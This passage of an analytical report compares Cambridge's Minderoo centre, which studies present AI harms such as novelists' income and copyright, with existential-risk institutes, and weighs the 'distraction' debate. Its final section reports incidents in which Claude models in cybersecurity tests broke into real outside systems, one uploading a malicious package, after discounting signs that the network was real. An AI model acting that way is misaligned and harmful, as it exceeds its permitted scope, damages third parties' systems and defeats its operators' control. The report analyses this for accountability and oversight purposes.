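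Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?* pointed out that the bill had no government backing when it appeared. The bill has not become law, and its published text still has blanks for a sponsoring MP's name and the limits on compensation. A future government could still use it as a model.

### What novelists told the centre

The centre's most widely reported work on generative AI was about fiction. In 2025, Clementine Collett, a research fellow there, surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 people in the book industry, such as editors and literary agents, and held group discussions. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) covers how they used the technology, how it was affecting their work and income, what they hoped and feared, and what they wanted the government to do. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity, was a partner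 in publishing the results that November.

The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* gives the main figures for novelists:

| Response | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Expect AI to reduce their future income | 85% |
| Know that their work has been used to train AI without permission or payment | 59% |
| Think AI is likely to replace their work entirely | 51% |
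| Have already lost income because of generative AI | 39% |

Even if Collett had drawn the 258 novelists at random, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so the true figure behind the 51% could be a minority or a clear majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because novelists who are anxious about AI have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, and a larger sample would not correct that.

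The 51% figure is a prediction, and novelists have no special knowledge of what future models will be able to do, although a widespread belief that the profession is doomed could discourage people from entering it. The 39% figure is closer to evidence of harm, because writers know when commissions stop, and some had lost the other work that supports their fiction. But they may not know why a client left, and the survey had no comparison group to show what would have happened without AI.

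The 59% figure needs the most caution. Authors may find their books in a published or leaked list of training material, but developers seldom disclose everything they used, so "know" probably covers both confirmed cases and strong suspicion. The true share could also be higher, since authors whose books were used without their knowledge would not have said yes. The survey shows that many working novelists believe companies have taken their books without asking, and that a substantial number report already losing money.

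The head of AI at the publisher Pan Macmillan responded with an open letter (Lloyd, *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*), thanking Collett and telling authors that the company understood their fears.

### The copyright dispute

Collett wants the law to make AI companies disclose their training data, and thinks it only fair that writers "are asked permission and paid" (quoted in The Bookseller's *Published novelists believe AI will entirely replace authors' work*). The Independent reported that 86% of respondents favoured an opt-in system, in which developers need permission first, and that 48% wanted a collective body to handle the licences.

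British law already has a copyright exception for computer analysis of text and data, but only for non-commercial research, as the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains. The government had proposed extending it to commercial training while letting copyright owners opt out. There is a serious case for such an exception. A model needs an enormous number of works, and finding and paying every owner could cost more than a small developer can afford, which would favour the largest companies. Developers can also move training abroad. Stability AI, a London company, was already training its models on American clusters in 2023, according to Glenster and Gilbert, who also feared that copyright worries would lead companies to lock data away from the public.

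An opt-out puts the burden on authors, who would have to find and mark every copy of their books online. They also could not easily withdraw a book from a model already trained on it. Collett's demand for transparency is the hardest part of her recommendation to reject, because even an opt-out works only if authors can check whether developers respected it.

The courts have not settled the matter. Getty Images, a picture agency, failed to persuade the High Court in 2025 that Stability AI had infringed its copyright in the UK, and took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons expects the appeal to leave some questions about AI and copyright open, as it explains in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

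Authors have done better politically. According to the Institute for the Future of Work, a campaign by Baroness Kidron had already forced the government to promise a report and an economic impact assessment by March 2026. The centre's study reached Parliament at a launch on 2 December 2025, attended by Vaz (2025), an MP who chairs a parliamentary group on publishing. A month later, 20 writers, publishers, lawyers, politicians and others discussed the study at the meeting described in the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026). On 18 March 2026 ministers announced that the opt-out was no longer their preferred option. Collett's figures may have helped, but they came late in a dispute that already involved many others.

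Nothing has yet replaced the opt-out. In August 2026, the government responded to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data, by promising only to look at best practice on transparency as part of a wider review. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter dated 13 October, the chair of the culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, complained that ministers had not set out what regulatory action they would take and asked which minister was responsible.

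### Responsible AI UK and the move to CISL

Outside the centre, Neff is deputy chief executive of Responsible AI UK, a national research programme with about £31 million of public money, and Professor of Responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London. Responsible AI UK had a representative on the TUC bill's committee. These posts make the director less dependent on the foundation, but the £31 million supports researchers across the country and is not the centre's budget.

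The centre itself still relies on the foundation, whose gift of July 2026 is worth an average of £1 million a year until 2029. It came with the move to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, which works with business leaders and policymakers on making the economy more sustainable. The centre now organises its research under three themes, listed by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy:

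- rights, responsibilities and accountability
- fair and sustainable societal transitions, which covers work, the economy and the environment
- protecting democracy and strengthening governance, including the governance of companies

One theme title again includes the word "accountability", which had disappeared from the list of themes in 2021. The theme on transitions also lists business as a collaborator, alongside civil society and policymakers.

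Neff described the move as "another avenue for us to translate research into impact", and CISL's chief executive, Lindsay Hooper, pointed to the institute's global business networks. There is a good argument for the move, since most companies buy AI rather than build it, and a large customer can demand test results that a supplier would not give an academic. With no AI Bill in prospect, persuading buyers may improve screening software sooner than lobbying ministers will.

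The objection is that a centre which set out to challenge corporate power now has reasons to stay on good terms with companies. The foundation's money reduces the financial risk, but researchers who rely on a company for access may still soften what they publish about it or choose an easier subject. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *AI & Technology* calls the centre independent, but also promises to help organisations "assess risk, manage trade-offs and guide responsible adoption", which is closer to advising companies than to investigating them. Companies can also ignore advice without facing the consequences that the TUC bill would have attached to an employer's failure.

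The move is too recent for any published work to show whether the centre will favour private help for companies or public scrutiny of them. If an employer in CISL's network had software that wrongly rejected applicants, for example, the centre could help fix the system in private, or it could publish what happened and name the company. To publish, it would need a clear right to do so, agreed before the research began.

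## How the centre differs from Cambridge's existential-risk institutes

When the Minderoo centre left CRASSH for CISL, it stayed outside the Institute for Technology and Humanity, where two other Cambridge centres study how much harm AI could do. Both take existential risk seriously, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Minderoo centre mostly studies how AI systems already affect people's rights, work and income, although one of the other two centres does both kinds of research.

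### The two institutes

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. It studies and tries to reduce risks "that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse", in the words of the Institute for Technology and Humanity. AI is only one of these risks. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a profile by the Cambridge science policy network CSaP, also lists staff and projects on health security and extreme risks to the global environment.

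The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, which had also funded the Conspiracy and Democracy project. CFI studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI, a very broad subject. In 2022, for example, CFI's Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth criticised companies that sold video-interview software as a cure for bias in hiring. The TUC's employment bill addresses a very similar problem. Other CFI researchers work on how to test and govern much more capable systems. Some people have worked at both institutes, including Jess Whittlestone, who later advised the UK government on AI policy, according to TIME.

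In November 2023 CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI became the founding members of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023). They are still part of it in 2026. Its *People* page lists Sonja Amadae as director of CSER and Rachel Adams as executive director of CFI.

### Harms, causes and remedies

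| | Minderoo centre | CSER | CFI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm feared | Loss of rights, income and democratic control; environmental damage | Extinction or the collapse of civilisation | Unfair systems now, dangerous ones later |
| Main cause | Powerful companies, and organisations that use their products without answering for the results | Misuse, accidents and poor preparation | Varies by project |
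| Typical evidence | Public records, surveys, studies of workplaces | Scenarios, expert judgement, past disasters | Philosophy, social research, tests of AI systems |
| Policies sought | Enforceable rights, disclosure, some bans | Safeguards and international agreements | Both sorts |
| Early funding | The foundation | Tallinn and other donors | Leverhulme Trust |

Both sides have assessed how well organisations meet a set of standards. The centre's 2022 audit measured police forces against legal and ethical standards. A year later, just before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a 42-point outline of good practice for frontier AI companies, and a team led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at CFI reviewed how far the companies' published safety policies met it. One of the researchers worried in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start* that new versions of frontier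 AI systems have unexpected abilities, which people sometimes discover only months after release. Some companies were testing and designing safeguards, but others were doing much less.

Both reviews are limited by their dependence on what an organisation chooses to publish. The audit could examine what had happened to identifiable people, such as Ed Bridges in Cardiff, while the CFI team was looking for precautions against possible future events. Even a company with a thorough policy can be wrong about what its next model will do.

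This difference also affects the remedy. Accountability in Bovens's sense works mostly after the fact, though it gives some protection to people affected later, and the threat of consequences may restrain a police force. Nobody could hold a company to account after human extinction, so people who fear that outcome want tests and limits before a company builds or releases a system. Prior tests are much less use to a jobseeker whom a well-tested product has wrongly rejected, so anyone who believes both dangers are real needs both kinds of rule.

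Both the centre and CSER have had donors with an interest in the technology companies they study. The Minderoo Foundation campaigns against large technology companies, while Tallinn, a CSER donor, was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, whose products CSER studies. Neither fact shows that a donor shaped any finding, and CSER's warnings do little to promote Tallinn's investments.

The centre has few links with the two institutes. CRASSH once hosted CSER too. Louise Hickman, a researcher at the centre, appeared on *The Good Robot*, the podcast that Drage and Mackereth host. The centre's 2023–24 report lists partners as varied as the International Committee of the Red Cross and the University of Sheffield, but neither institute. The centre did gather contributions from 17 Cambridge researchers for evidence to the United Nations on its Global Digital Compact, so it was willing to work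 across the university.

### Bletchley and the AI Fringe

The two agendas competed for attention in the first week of November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that the government had limited the summit to the safety of the most advanced foundation models. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth included democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers thought national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle bias and job losses.

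Many academics disliked this choice. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic’* (2024), Lulu Shi of Oxford calls the focus on extinction dangerous because it draws debate away from harms such as surveillance of marginalised groups. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes three rival analyses of the problem within the Bletchley summit itself, and a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between them.

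Neff spent the week at the AI Fringe, a wider set of events in London for campaigners, academics and industry. Responsible AI UK was a founding partner of the Fringe. She moderated a session on how automation was already changing British workplaces, and the next day joined a panel on work and skills. She also discussed AI-generated images of child abuse on BBC radio.

In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023) wrote that "AI safety isn't just a challenge for the future". In the same entry, she lists an "existential threat" among the risks that had caught the public's attention, along with privacy and research integrity, but does not say how likely it is. After the Prime Minister's speech on 26 October, she complained that training people to use AI, strengthening regulators and passing meaningful legislation were not up for discussion at Bletchley, although "they are the policies that people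 care about".

Neff was complaining about the agenda and did not deny that advanced AI could be catastrophic. On the eve of the summit she credited it with "important horizon scanning" of safety concerns at an international level, and praised a new doctoral programme in AI safety at York. She also expected two social scientists attending the summit, Genevieve Bell and Alondra Nelson, to represent sociotechnical research well. She made these remarks in 2023, when the most capable public model was GPT-4, and they may not reflect her views in 2026.

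### The distraction argument

Neff's complaint resembles a stronger claim, that talk of extinction does active damage by drawing attention away from present harms. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, make the case in a medical ethics journal. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The public, lawmakers and funders have limited attention and money for AI.
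2. Extinction is such a dramatic subject that it gets more than its share.
3. The extra share comes out of what present harms would have received, and not from subjects unrelated to AI.
4. Present harms deserve that share more.

The first premise is plainly true. The second is plausible for headlines, although extinction is a weak competitor because it moves people so little. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

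People argue most about the fourth. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, warned readers to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and pointed to harms that were already happening. Jecker and colleagues add that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from statistics, as astronomers can for asteroid strikes. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a similar editorial in *Nature*, CSER co-founder Huw Price argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price is right that calling a risk "speculative" is no reason to dismiss it. But his principle only helps decide which risks deserve attention, not how a minister should divide a budget between a possible catastrophe and a known injustice. Jecker and colleagues, too, want to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns.

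Critics often question the companies' motives too. In Goodman's (2026) interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru calls the companies' position "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit them in place of liability under existing law. That is a good reason to distrust the legislation a company prefers, but it does little to show that the danger is imaginary. CSER was warning about the danger a decade before ChatGPT made it a commercial subject.

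### Testing for distraction

The third premise is empirical, but for a long time people on both sides simply asserted their answer. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 from Britain and 1,500 from the United States, and the third had 4,800 from the United States.

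Three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Later versions also asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

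If the distraction argument holds for public concern, reading about extinction should lower the ratings of immediate harms. These are the changes compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
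| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses tested. Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2, which just misses the usual threshold of 0.05 and would be a fairly serious effect if it were real. It did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and in which each participant rated every harm instead of one from each category. On balance, the experiments are evidence against distraction, though some doubt remains about perceived impact.

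They also support what Neff said about the public. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

But participants using a rating scale can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on one subject loses that morning for the other. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but their main test relies on ratings. It also measures the effect of reading five headlines once, and months of coverage might have a larger effect. Hoes is suitably modest in a University of Zurich announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

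Evidence about money and policy is thinner. Britain gave its Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million in 2023, about three times what Responsible AI UK received that year. *After the Summit* (2023) records that the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley summit. Ministers evidently thought the taskforce's subject more urgent, but Responsible AI UK might not have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and it won its funding when the alarm was at its height. In the same week as the summit, President Biden signed an executive order, since revoked, that covered discrimination, privacy and workers as well as dangerous models, and ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mostly on present harms.

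A House of Lords committee also recognised the trade-off. It said that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, but accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

The best British example of displacement is Burnham's recent wish to settle international principles before an AI Bill, which leaves jobseekers waiting for a negotiation about something else. But ministers had avoided an AI Bill for the previous three years without this reason, so it may only be a new justification for what they already preferred.

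### Attempts at reconciliation

Researchers with Cambridge ties were trying to end the quarrel well before Bletchley. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at CFI, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the division into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake and that the connections between them deserved more attention. One such connection is that a regulator that learns to inspect police software will have staff and legal precedents when it needs to inspect something more dangerous.

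Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in 2020 and found that "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: whether the AI systems exist yet, how soon their effects will come, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. The centre's work does not fall at one end of all four. Collett's survey of novelists, for example, covers both income they have already lost and their forecasts about future systems. These four questions describe the field better than a division into two camps, although they do not settle which research to fund.

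In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a political solution based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people can support the same policy for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute unresolved. Someone worried about biased recruitment software and someone worried about losing control of AI might both vote to give outside inspectors access to a company's systems. The agreement would probably be harder to maintain once the inspectors had to decide what to test first.

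In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but still regard debates about superintelligence as an obstacle to effective governance.

### The foundation's existential-threats staff

By 2026 the centre's donor, the Minderoo Foundation, was also working on existential risk. On 14 May the foundation held a roundtable at Parliament House in Canberra with three Australian ministers and a group of experts. Its *Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (2026) lists Tim Rutherford, the foundation's Head of Existential Threats, and a senior adviser on the same subject among the attendees.

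The participants discussed seven priorities. Some could have come from the centre: a duty of care for digital platforms, backed by a right to sue; protection against fully automated decisions; and a fair share for creators whose work trains AI. Others would suit CSER or CFI, such as a better-funded AI Safety Institute with enforcement powers and a national capacity to test models before deployment. The remaining priorities were data centres and leadership in the Indo-Pacific.

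This looks much like the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas recommended, and it suggests that one government programme can serve both concerns. It may also have been easy to reach, because none of the seven priorities deals directly with extinction or with limits on how capable a model may become. The emphasis was on trust as a way to speed up AI adoption.

The Minderoo Foundation was interested in catastrophe before the centre existed. Its *Artificial Intelligence* says that in 2019 the foundation supported unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. It also mentions the two governments' later agreement that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The talks may have helped, but the timing of the agreement is weak evidence that they did. The foundation's interest has not visibly changed the centre's programme, whose current themes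 do not mention existential risk.

### Control and accountability in one incident

Events in 2026 made the two agendas harder to separate. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company said the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

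A researcher at CSER would probably ask first about control. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. If a more capable model behaved the same way, its operators might not be able to contain the damage. The centre would usually ask who set up the test, who had to warn the owners of the systems, and who could penalise the company, and these questions apply just as well.

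Anirudh Dinesh prefers the second kind of question. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, he describes another incident that year, involving the AI company Hugging Face, as "a chain of poor human decisions" rather than a rogue AI escaping. That description is half right for the Anthropic case. People made the configuration error, and without it the models could not have reached anyone. But the error would have been only a minor embarrassment if the models had stopped when they encountered signs of a real network. Investigating only the staff, or only the models, would miss one of the two causes.

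Some of the critics from 2023 now use the companies' own warnings in their arguments. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI’s existential crisis*, argue that when AI companies warn of existential risks from their technology, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. The public can do so without settling how likely extinction is. If a company says its product might be catastrophic, regulators have a strong reason to ask what it is doing about the risk.
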